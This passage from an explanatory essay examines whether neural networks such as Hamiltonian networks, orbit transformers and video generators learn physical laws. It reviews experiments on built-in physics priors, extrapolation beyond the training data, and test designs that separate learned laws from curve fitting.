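Hamiltonian motion is also *symplectic*, which implies that a cloud of nearby starting states keeps the same volume as it moves. Adding a penalty that pushed neural ODEs towards this property gave no real benefit on long forecasts.

It did help to build in a much simpler assumption, that position changes at the rate given by velocity, so that the network had to learn only the acceleration. Neural ODEs with this *second-order* structure performed almost as well as the Hamiltonian networks. A gap remained for chains of pendulums described by angles, where the energy is a simpler function than the acceleration, but not for spring pendulums in Cartesian coordinates, where the two functions are about equally complicated. This explains less about the original 2019 Hamiltonian networks, which computed the whole energy with one network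 and had no second-order rule built in.

Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, had also found little overall benefit from building in physics, using harder data. They trained networks on 17 datasets, mostly images, of systems including springs, pendulums, orbiting bodies and molecules. Each network inferred a state from five observations and learned to predict the next 60. The researchers then measured how long its forecasts stayed accurate over 256 to 1,000 steps. A neural ODE trained to run both forwards and backwards in time did best on 11 of the 17 datasets. Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks gave no significant overall improvement, and the Lagrangian one was about five times slower to train. But when the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks learned a system well, their long forecasts were consistently good, while those of other networks varied more.

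Both studies measured forecast accuracy, and neither included an attempt to extract a law. A second-order network can forecast as well as a Hamiltonian one without providing a potential to fit a formula to, so these results don't show which design is better for microscope AI.

### Adding physics to an orbit transformer

Christou and colleagues tested several of these assumptions on the kind of transformer at the centre of the dispute over orbits. They kept next-token prediction and trained each version on the same 100,000 one-planet systems, adding one or more pieces of physics:

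- With *relative coordinates*, the network predicts changes in the planet's position relative to its star.
- With *angular-momentum supervision*, an extra output has to report the planet's angular momentum during training. The network doesn't use this output when it forecasts.
- The *pairwise adapter* is a small network that looks at the last two positions of each body. It proposes a step for the planet and raises the probability of tokens near that step.
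- The *temporal loss* makes another small network predict how the transformer's activations for a planet will change, given how far the planet moves.

For each pair of bodies, the adapter computes the squared distance, the squared relative motion and the dot product of the two vectors. From these three numbers it computes coefficients α and β, and proposes the step

d = the sum over other bodies of α × (separation) + β × (relative motion)

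This has the form of Newton's stepping rule, with β continuing the straight line and α bending the path towards the star. But the three inputs include neither the star's mass nor the time step, so α can't be exactly right for every system.

The table compares forecasts over 128 steps (averages of three training runs) with the earlier force test, which used 25 labels per orbit. The last column gives the average direction cosine (1 is perfect) from one pre-training run per version.

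| Version | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Absolute + angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Absolute + force as a training target | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative + temporal loss | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise adapter | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise adapter + temporal loss | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The model that forecast best came last in this table on forces. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the force test switches off the adapter's proposed step, the part that most resembles a force. Even so, as with context length, the model that forecast best was a poor choice for learning about forces.

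More surprisingly, networks that were trained to output forces during pre-training made worse forecasts on average and learned forces no better afterwards. One possible reason is that a squared-error penalty on forces is dominated by the few strongest ones, as in the fine-tuning test of Vafa and colleagues. The force column is also noisy. A variant that computed the same force target by a different route scored only 0.09, compared with 0.28. Because nearly identical methods differed that much, the temporal loss's score of 0.54 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. All versions were also given unfamiliar systems in this test, with stars about 100 times as heavy as the heaviest in pre-training.

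### Does the physics explain the gains?

Any extra training target might help, regardless of which quantity the network has to report. To test this, Christou and colleagues trained five networks to report a quantity that changes along the orbit, scaled to the same typical size as angular momentum.

| Extra target | Mean forecast error (AU²) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.13 |
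| Non-conserved quantity | 2.02 | 0.25 |

Supervising the network on angular momentum gave a lower forecast error than using no target in all five pairs of runs, but lower than using the non-conserved target in only three of five. The gain over no target is much smaller in the medians than in the means, because one bad run accounts for most of the average error without a target. When both networks received the velocities and masses as inputs, angular-momentum supervision still reduced the mean forecast error from 0.23 to 0.14. But the predicted orbits conserved angular momentum far worse, with an average drift of 15.1 instead of 0.66. A network can therefore learn to output a conserved quantity without generating motion that conserves it.

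The control for the pairwise, geometric adapter was a generic adapter of almost exactly the same size that received raw coordinates and could output any step. Across 12 rotated versions of the test systems, the mean error was 0.24 with the generic adapter, 0.17 with no adapter and 0.11 with the geometric adapter. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement comes from the geometry rather than the extra weights. On the unrotated systems, however, the geometric adapter did better in only two of five paired comparisons.

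The temporal loss did worst when the experiments were repeated. When the researchers chose its weight on validation data and trained four new pairs of relative-coordinate networks, the forecast error rose from 0.13 to 0.24.

None of this made acceleration easy to read from the frozen networks. Christou and colleagues fitted linear probes to four versions with relative coordinates, two of them with the adapter, and the probes' squared errors were about 99% of what always predicting zero would give. By contrast, Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 with their frozen probe. Christou and colleagues used a hundredth as many training systems as the original orbit experiment, and their score gives most weight to the strongest accelerations. Either difference might explain the gap, but the result shows that such transformers don't automatically represent force in a linearly readable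 form, even with relative geometry built in.

### Learned mechanics from images

The same study's image experiments come closest to full mechanics. They extend the pendulum comparison described earlier, between repeated feature prediction and learned mechanics, to three more systems. For the learned mechanics, the researchers supplied the kinetic energy, including the masses and lengths of a double pendulum's two arms, and left the potential to be learned. For a damped pendulum they also supplied the form of the friction, so that

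acceleration = −(slope of the potential) − (learned positive coefficient) × velocity

To isolate the effect of the energy function, they trained a control that predicts the acceleration freely. It had the same starting states, labels and numerical solver. The table gives typical position errors over 400 steps, in radians, or metres for the spring:

| System | Repeated feature prediction | Free acceleration | Energy function |
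|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pendulum | 0.88 | 0.248 | 0.215 |
| Damped pendulum | 1.13 | 0.0446 | 0.0448 |
| Spring | 3.15 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Double pendulum, upper arm | 0.57 | 0.180 | 0.178 |

The pattern is clear, although the first column comes from one to three training runs and the others from five. Nearly all the improvement came from stepping an explicit position and velocity forward with a learned acceleration, as Gruver and colleagues would have predicted. Part of the improvement may come from extra information, because the models with either kind of mechanics were trained with accelerations from the simulator as labels and the feature predictor was not.

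The energy function mattered more for consistency. It reduced the typical drift in energy from 0.0059 to 0.00015 on the simple pendulum and from 0.0022 to 0.00022 on the spring. But when the researchers trained both versions on next states instead of accelerations, the version without an energy function tracked the double pendulum's energy better.

### When the built-in assumption is false

A Hamiltonian network always returns a conserved quantity, whether or not the system has one. Greydanus and colleagues tried theirs on recordings of a real pendulum with a little friction:

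| Real pendulum | Ordinary network | Hamiltonian network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss (× 1,000) | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Test loss (× 1,000) | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Energy error (× 1,000) | 390 | 14 |

The Hamiltonian network's error in fitting the motion was nearly three times that of the ordinary network, and it roughly conserved energy that the real pendulum was losing. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation. Its energy error was still much lower, because the pendulum lost little energy and the ordinary network drifted further from the true value. The energy error alone would therefore not reveal the false assumption that energy is conserved. Comparing the two networks' fitting errors does reveal it, which is a good reason to train a less constrained network alongside any structured one.

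Friction also reverses the ranking in the 2020 particle study. On undamped springs, the flattened Hamiltonian network's error was between a third and a ninth of the L1 graph network's, but on damped springs it was about 17% higher. The difference on damped springs may be small because the simulator creates drag by adding a term in position times velocity to the potential, and a Hamiltonian network scored only on accelerations could learn the same term.

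One of Botev and colleagues' image datasets shows springs of varying colour losing energy to friction. An ordinary neural ODE's forecasts stayed accurate for 98% of the test length, compared with 41% and 0% for the two physics-based networks, although the second had also failed without friction. Training the neural ODE to run backwards as well was the best method overall, but here it reduced the figure to 26%. The differences were much smaller on damped pendulums, where most networks did poorly.

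Researchers can add a friction term to a Hamiltonian network, but they have to suspect friction first. Gruver and colleagues found that a second-order neural ODE matched such a network on damped pendulums with far fewer weights. On simulated walking robots, whose feet strike the ground and whose motors add energy, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system tested.

One-way forces are a deeper problem for energy functions than friction is. Suppose a potential U produced the pull that an upper grain's wake exerts on a lower grain in the Emory group's dusty plasma. That pull depends on the upper grain's position, so the mixed second derivative of U with respect to the two positions isn't zero. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the force on the upper grain must also depend on the lower grain's position. So no ordinary potential can describe a purely one-way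 influence. A network built on a potential would have to spread the force over both grains, and the resulting formula might look plausible.

Pairwise messages can also lead to wrong predictions. Christou and colleagues added a second planet that exerted no force, so the first planet's true orbit did not change. The pairwise network's error rose from 0.6 to as much as 12,800 AU², while repeating the last position gave an error of 5.1 AU². The network's adapter receives no masses and had processed only one planet at a time, so it probably treated the second planet as another star. Running the network separately on each star–planet pair removed the problem, but only by adding the assumption that planets exert no force on one another.

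### What a general-purpose model lacks

The case for built-in structure is that it gives the law a definite place in the network, such as a message or a potential, so a researcher knows where to look and roughly what kind of formula to expect. An ordinary transformer has no such place. The orbit experiments of Christou and colleagues suggest that adding some physics to a transformer can improve its forecasts without creating a representation of force that researchers can read.

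One workaround would be to train a structured network on the transformer's predictions and extract a formula from that network. This could work well for learning about the world, but it wouldn't reliably show how the transformer makes its predictions. A planet that follows Kepler's laws has an inverse-square acceleration whether or not the transformer computed a force to predict its path. The structured network could therefore return Newton's law even if the transformer only continues ellipses.

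The approach also requires someone to choose the structure. This is easy for planets, because physicists already know the bodies, the relevant quantities and the likely form of the law. A language model's training data covers many subjects for which nobody knows the equivalents. If a researcher imposed pairwise interactions or a conserved quantity on one of these subjects, the extracted formula would have that form whether or not the subject did. Comparing its fit with a less constrained network's would expose some false assumptions, but it wouldn't show what to assume instead.

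## Does success outside the training data show that a law was learned?

When a network has no fixed place for a law, researchers often judge it by how well it predicts cases outside its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, for instance, expect a model with the true law to make reasonable predictions "under any circumstances". The argument from success has three premises:

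1. The test cases differ from the training data in a way that matters.
2. The network predicts them correctly.
3. A network that had not learned the law would get them wrong.

Experiments can show fairly easily whether a network succeeds outside its training data. Concluding from success that the network learned the law also assumes that a network without the law would fail. This is often false, because a curve fitter can pass many such tests. Concluding from failure that the network lacks the law assumes that a network with the law would get the cases right. This is often false too, because a network can apply the right law to the wrong starting state.

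### Five ways to leave the training data

| Change | Example | What success suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer forecast | 400 steps instead of 64 | Errors stay small when the network continues from its own output | Any stable curve, such as a fixed ellipse |
| New parameter values | A heavier star | The rule holds beyond the trained range | An ellipse fit, or inputs that already contain the law |
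| More bodies | Ten particles instead of six | The effects of separate bodies add up | A wrong force law whose effects add up |
| New combination of familiar features | Familiar objects in an unfamiliar grouping | The network handles the features separately | Very similar groupings in training |
| Intervention or changed law | A star that doubles in mass | The forecast follows the cause of the motion | A quick refit to the new positions |

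An intervention that changes the law should be treated separately from one that leaves it unchanged. If an experimenter replaces inverse-square gravity with an inverse-cube force, a network that has learned the inverse-square law should make wrong predictions. Those errors can be evidence of what it learned. If the force implied by its predictions still falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, the network is still using the old law.

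### Why ordinary networks extrapolate badly

Many networks are built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. With enough pieces, it can follow any smooth curve closely within the training range, but beyond that range it soon continues in a straight line.

Suppose a ReLU network learns the force 1/r² almost perfectly for distances between 1 and 2. At r = 2 the force is 0.25 and its slope, −2/r³, is −0.25. If the network continues along that slope, it predicts

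force = 0.25 − 0.25(r − 2)

| Distance | Network | True force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |

The predicted force falls to zero at r = 3 and becomes repulsive at larger distances. More data from the same range would not help. The network is also wrong at short distances, where continuing the slope at r = 1 gives a force of 2 at r = 0.5 instead of 4.

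In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that, in an idealised limit of infinite width, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network's output approaches a constant along any direction from the origin. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

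They also proved that such a network can extrapolate correctly if the target is linear and the training data surround the origin in every direction. In their tests, errors were much larger when one input never varied or took only positive values. The orbits of Liu and colleagues have such a fixed input, GM. Networks whose units compute a different curve, such as the hyperbolic tangent, extrapolated well when the target had the same shape as that curve, but not when it had another shape.

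Xu and colleagues recommend building the nonlinear part of a law into the network or its inputs. They trained graph networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. Networks given only masses, positions and velocities did poorly on unfamiliar masses and distances. They extrapolated better when the researchers also supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of the body exerting the pull times the displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. Apart from a constant, that quantity is the acceleration given by Newton's law, so the improvement shows only that the networks had learned to add up and scale these inputs.

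Logarithmic scales, which Lemos and colleagues used for the Solar System, have a similar effect. On those scales the inverse-square law is a straight line with slope −2, so a ReLU network that continues its last slope gets the correct 0.111 at r = 3. But it will also continue any other law as a power of distance. Suppose the true force is e^(−r) and training again covers distances from 1 to 2. On logarithmic scales the slope of this force is −r, which is −2 at the edge of the training range. Beyond r = 2 the network would therefore predict an inverse-square law, even though the training data did not follow one. At r = 10 its predicted force would be about 120 times too strong.

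The theorems don't cover the orbit transformers, which predict a position by choosing from a list of bins. The last bin is at 50 AU, so these networks cannot predict a position beyond that, whatever law they have learned.

### A formula that extrapolated better than its network

The dark matter experiment is a common argument for turning networks into formulas. Cranmer and colleagues used a simulation with 215,854 clumps of dark matter and predicted δ, the fraction by which the density around a clump exceeds the average. The formula they extracted is

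δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M)

e = the sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆d)^C₇)

Here M is the clump's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, d is the distance to that neighbour, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. On the full data, the formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand and 0.421 for a constant.

When the researchers left the densest 20% of clumps (those with δ above 1) out of the training data, the search still returned a formula of the same form. The formula's error was only 10% higher on the excluded clumps than on the training data, while the network's error more than doubled.

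This is good evidence that the formula is the safer choice for dense regions. It is much weaker evidence that the formula is a law, because nobody knows the exact relationship to compare it with. Perhaps many short, smooth formulas would have extrapolated about as well. Scoring the hand-designed formula on the same missing clumps would test this. The researchers also chose those clumps by the value to be predicted, not by the inputs. Some of them may have had ordinary neighbours, so the test partly measures whether a method can output values larger than any in its training data.

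### More bodies, longer orbits and heavier stars

Cranmer's earlier graph networks handled extra bodies better when their messages had few components, even when they had only two for a three-dimensional force. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that these two-component messages hold a projection of the force, which leaves out part of it. Success with more bodies therefore supports the claim that a network adds up separate contributions, but it is weak evidence that each contribution is right. A network that approximated 1/r² with straight line segments could also succeed, as long as the distances between bodies stayed within the range used in training.

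Christou and colleagues tested their orbit transformers on a wider set of changes. The table gives the mean squared forecast error in AU², over 64 steps except where stated:

| Test | Relative positions | Relative + temporal loss | Pairwise adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference systems | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Eccentricity 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Eccentricity 0.75 | 1.63 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Higher mass | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
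| Lower mass | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 400 steps | 16.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Four planets | 104 | 104 | 50,222 |

The eccentricity tests stay within the training range. In the published distribution, about 14% of the training orbits have an eccentricity above 0.45 and about 1% have one above 0.75. The larger errors therefore show that the networks do worse on rare orbits, or that elongated orbits are harder to predict because a planet moves very fast near the star. They are weak evidence of how the networks would handle new kinds of orbits. The first premise fails more often than the label "out-of-distribution" suggests. It is also in doubt for the frozen-probe results in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, because the test orbits may have come from the training distribution.

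The effect of mass is also hard to test. In a second, broader set of tests, the relative-position network had an error of 119.7 AU² on stars heavier than any in training. But its error was 119.5 AU² on that set's own nominal systems, so the failure can't be due to the heavier stars alone. The failure on four-planet systems is ambiguous as well. Every network did worse than simply repeating the last position, which gave an error of 97 AU². But training had included only one planet per system, so the networks may have failed to work out which position belonged to which planet, whatever physics they had learned.

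After fine-tuning the networks on forces around a star of one solar mass, the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training. Doubling the mass doesn't change the correct force directions, but the average direction cosine fell from 0.54 to 0.41 for the best network and from 0.34 to 0.27 for the ordinary one. A network that got the direction from the planet's current position alone would not have been affected. These networks probably also relied on how far the planet had moved between steps, which depends on the star's mass.

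The other comparison uses the mirror image of an orbit, which runs in the opposite direction but follows Newton's law equally well. For the network with the pairwise adapter, reflection raised the forecast error from 0.063 to 1.71 AU². The adapter's own proposed step reflects exactly with the orbit, so the rest of the transformer had evidently learned something specific to the original direction. Shifting the whole system sideways left the error unchanged, but that was guaranteed because the network uses positions relative to the star.

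### Simulated balls and generated video

Kang and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on videos of simulated balls. In the simplest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The network received three frames and generated the rest of a 32-frame video, and a program measured the ball's velocity in the generated frames. With 3 million training videos, the largest network in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized network was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

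When training covered only slow and fast balls, the networks tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it resembled one of those groups. When the gap between the trained speeds was narrower, they filled in the missing speeds correctly. They also predicted collisions well for missing velocities that lay between trained ones, but not for those outside the trained range. Another network, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse for no reason, which is hard to reconcile with a learned law of inertia. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based" because the network imitates the most similar training example.

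The video format may still be part of the cause. Motion at constant speed follows a linear rule, which a ReLU network that receives positions as numbers could extend beyond the training data under the conditions Xu and colleagues describe. A video generator receives compressed images and must first infer the position from them, much as an orbit transformer must learn where its bins lie.

The network did better on new combinations of objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. When the network had trained on 6 combinations, human judges called 67% of its videos of unfamiliar combinations physically implausible. When it had trained on 60, they called 10% implausible. For familiar combinations, the figure was 2% or 3%. Part of the improvement may come from the amount of data, which also grew tenfold. The judges also flagged only videos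 that looked wrong, so they could miss a ball that took a smooth but incorrect path.

Work from 2026 is more favourable to video models and better separates the possible causes of failure. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning in video, reports that models generally do worse when a scene involves several laws in turn than when it involves one. The models often fail to carry the position and velocity at the end of one stage into the next. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) finds that a frozen video generator encodes an approaching collision before it produces the pixels, even though objects in its videos pass through walls. A small added network that uses this information cut such violations from 74% to 16% across six generators. So an implausible video does not show that the generator lacked the relevant information.

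Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six large video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. None could produce a normal swing beforehand. The training penalised only errors in the video, with no term for any law. The researchers then tested three effects separately:

- The lamp should swing most strongly when the shaking matches its natural frequency.
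- It should stay on the arc that its rod allows.
- Wide swings should take longer than narrow ones. For a pendulum with natural period T₀ and a swing of θ radians to each side, the period is about T₀(1 + θ²/16). A more exact formula gives a period 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10.

All six generators reproduced the first effect and five reproduced all three, although the effect of wide swings accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in training. The last two tests were lenient, because a generator passed if its typical result was closer to the true value than to the simpler approximation. Reproducing a little over half the true effect was therefore enough. A generator could also pass the third test without computing any force if it learned how the period varies with the width of the swing, which would be the pendulum's equivalent of a Keplerian model.

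Given a single frame of a lamp at 60 degrees, one generator, Hunyuan, left the lamp hanging motionless in the air. Given two seconds of a true swing that ended in the same position, it continued the swing, and the period lengthened correctly with the width of the swing. The single-frame failure therefore came from misjudging the lamp's state, but a test with only single frames would have wrongly suggested that the generator lacked the regularity.

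### Passing without the law and failing with it

A program that solves Kepler's equation can forecast an orbit of any size or eccentricity arbitrarily far ahead without computing a force. It can handle an unfamiliar star, because it can work out the period from past positions, and any number of planets that don't pull on one another. In the orbit testbed, it would pass the first four kinds of test in the table at the start of this section. The third premise therefore fails for all four, at least if the question is whether a network has learned Newton's law rather than Kepler's.

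An inaccurate long forecast doesn't show that a network failed to learn the law. Suppose a network applies Newton's law exactly but misreads the radius of a circular orbit as 1.01 AU instead of 1 AU. Its predicted period is then 1.5% too long, and after ten years the predicted planet is 53 degrees behind the real one and about 0.9 AU away. A Keplerian model that misread the radius in the same way would make the same error, so a long forecast can't distinguish the two.

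Christou and colleagues measured this effect with simulated pendulums. They changed the ratio of gravity to length, estimated the change from 32 frames of motion, and forecast the next 400 steps. The table gives the typical error in the angle, in radians:

| Equation of motion | State estimated from images | True state |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pendulum law | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| Learned energy function | 0.62 | 0.0013 |
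| Learned acceleration | 0.62 | 0.0077 |

The exact pendulum law forecasts far better than either learned version when given the true state, but all three do equally poorly when given states estimated from images. A researcher who tested only the forecasts from estimated states might wrongly conclude that a model with the exact law had not learned it.

Some tests are impossible to pass because the input leaves out information the model needs. Another experiment made the pendulum 50% longer without changing its appearance, then gave the model two images. Two images reveal the angle and velocity but not the length. The error of the model with learned mechanics rose from 0.22 to 0.99 radians, but this increase does not show whether the model had learned the right kind of law.

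### Tests that separate rival explanations

A good test compares the law with a specific alternative. For orbits the alternative might be a fitted ellipse, and for video the nearest training example. The experimenter picks a case where the two predictions differ by more than the network's usual error. Interventions are best because they can change the cause of the motion without changing the earlier motion. The doubled star does this for orbits, and forced detours do something similar for taxi routes.

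Li and colleagues show how to score such a test. In 24 unfamiliar cases, they halved, stopped or switched the earthquake's shaking after six seconds, which gave 63 altered versions. They then compared the predicted change with the true change:

score = typical error in the predicted change / typical size of the true change

A perfect forecast scores 0, and one in which the lamp only moves with the ceiling scores 1. The score uses the difference between two forecasts with the same history, which removes some of the errors they share. Five of the six generators scored below 0.5 on between 53 and 63 of the alterations, and the sixth did so on 27.

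Scoring predictions soon after the change, before a curve fitter can adapt, also leaves little time for errors to build up. It helps to give the network the true state too, or at least to check separately that it has read the state correctly. Mirror images are an easier test because the experimenter needs to know only that the same law applies to both versions.

A good test of the original orbit transformer would be to suddenly increase the star's mass from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Both values lie within the training range, so only the jump is new. For a planet at 1 AU, the extra pull moves it about 2 bins from the old curve after one week and about 9 after two. The network could detect the change within a few weekly steps, long before the planet had traced enough of its new orbit to fit an ellipse reliably to the rounded positions. Repeating the jump with other masses and at other distances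 would show whether the response is proportional to the star's mass and inversely proportional to the square of the distance.
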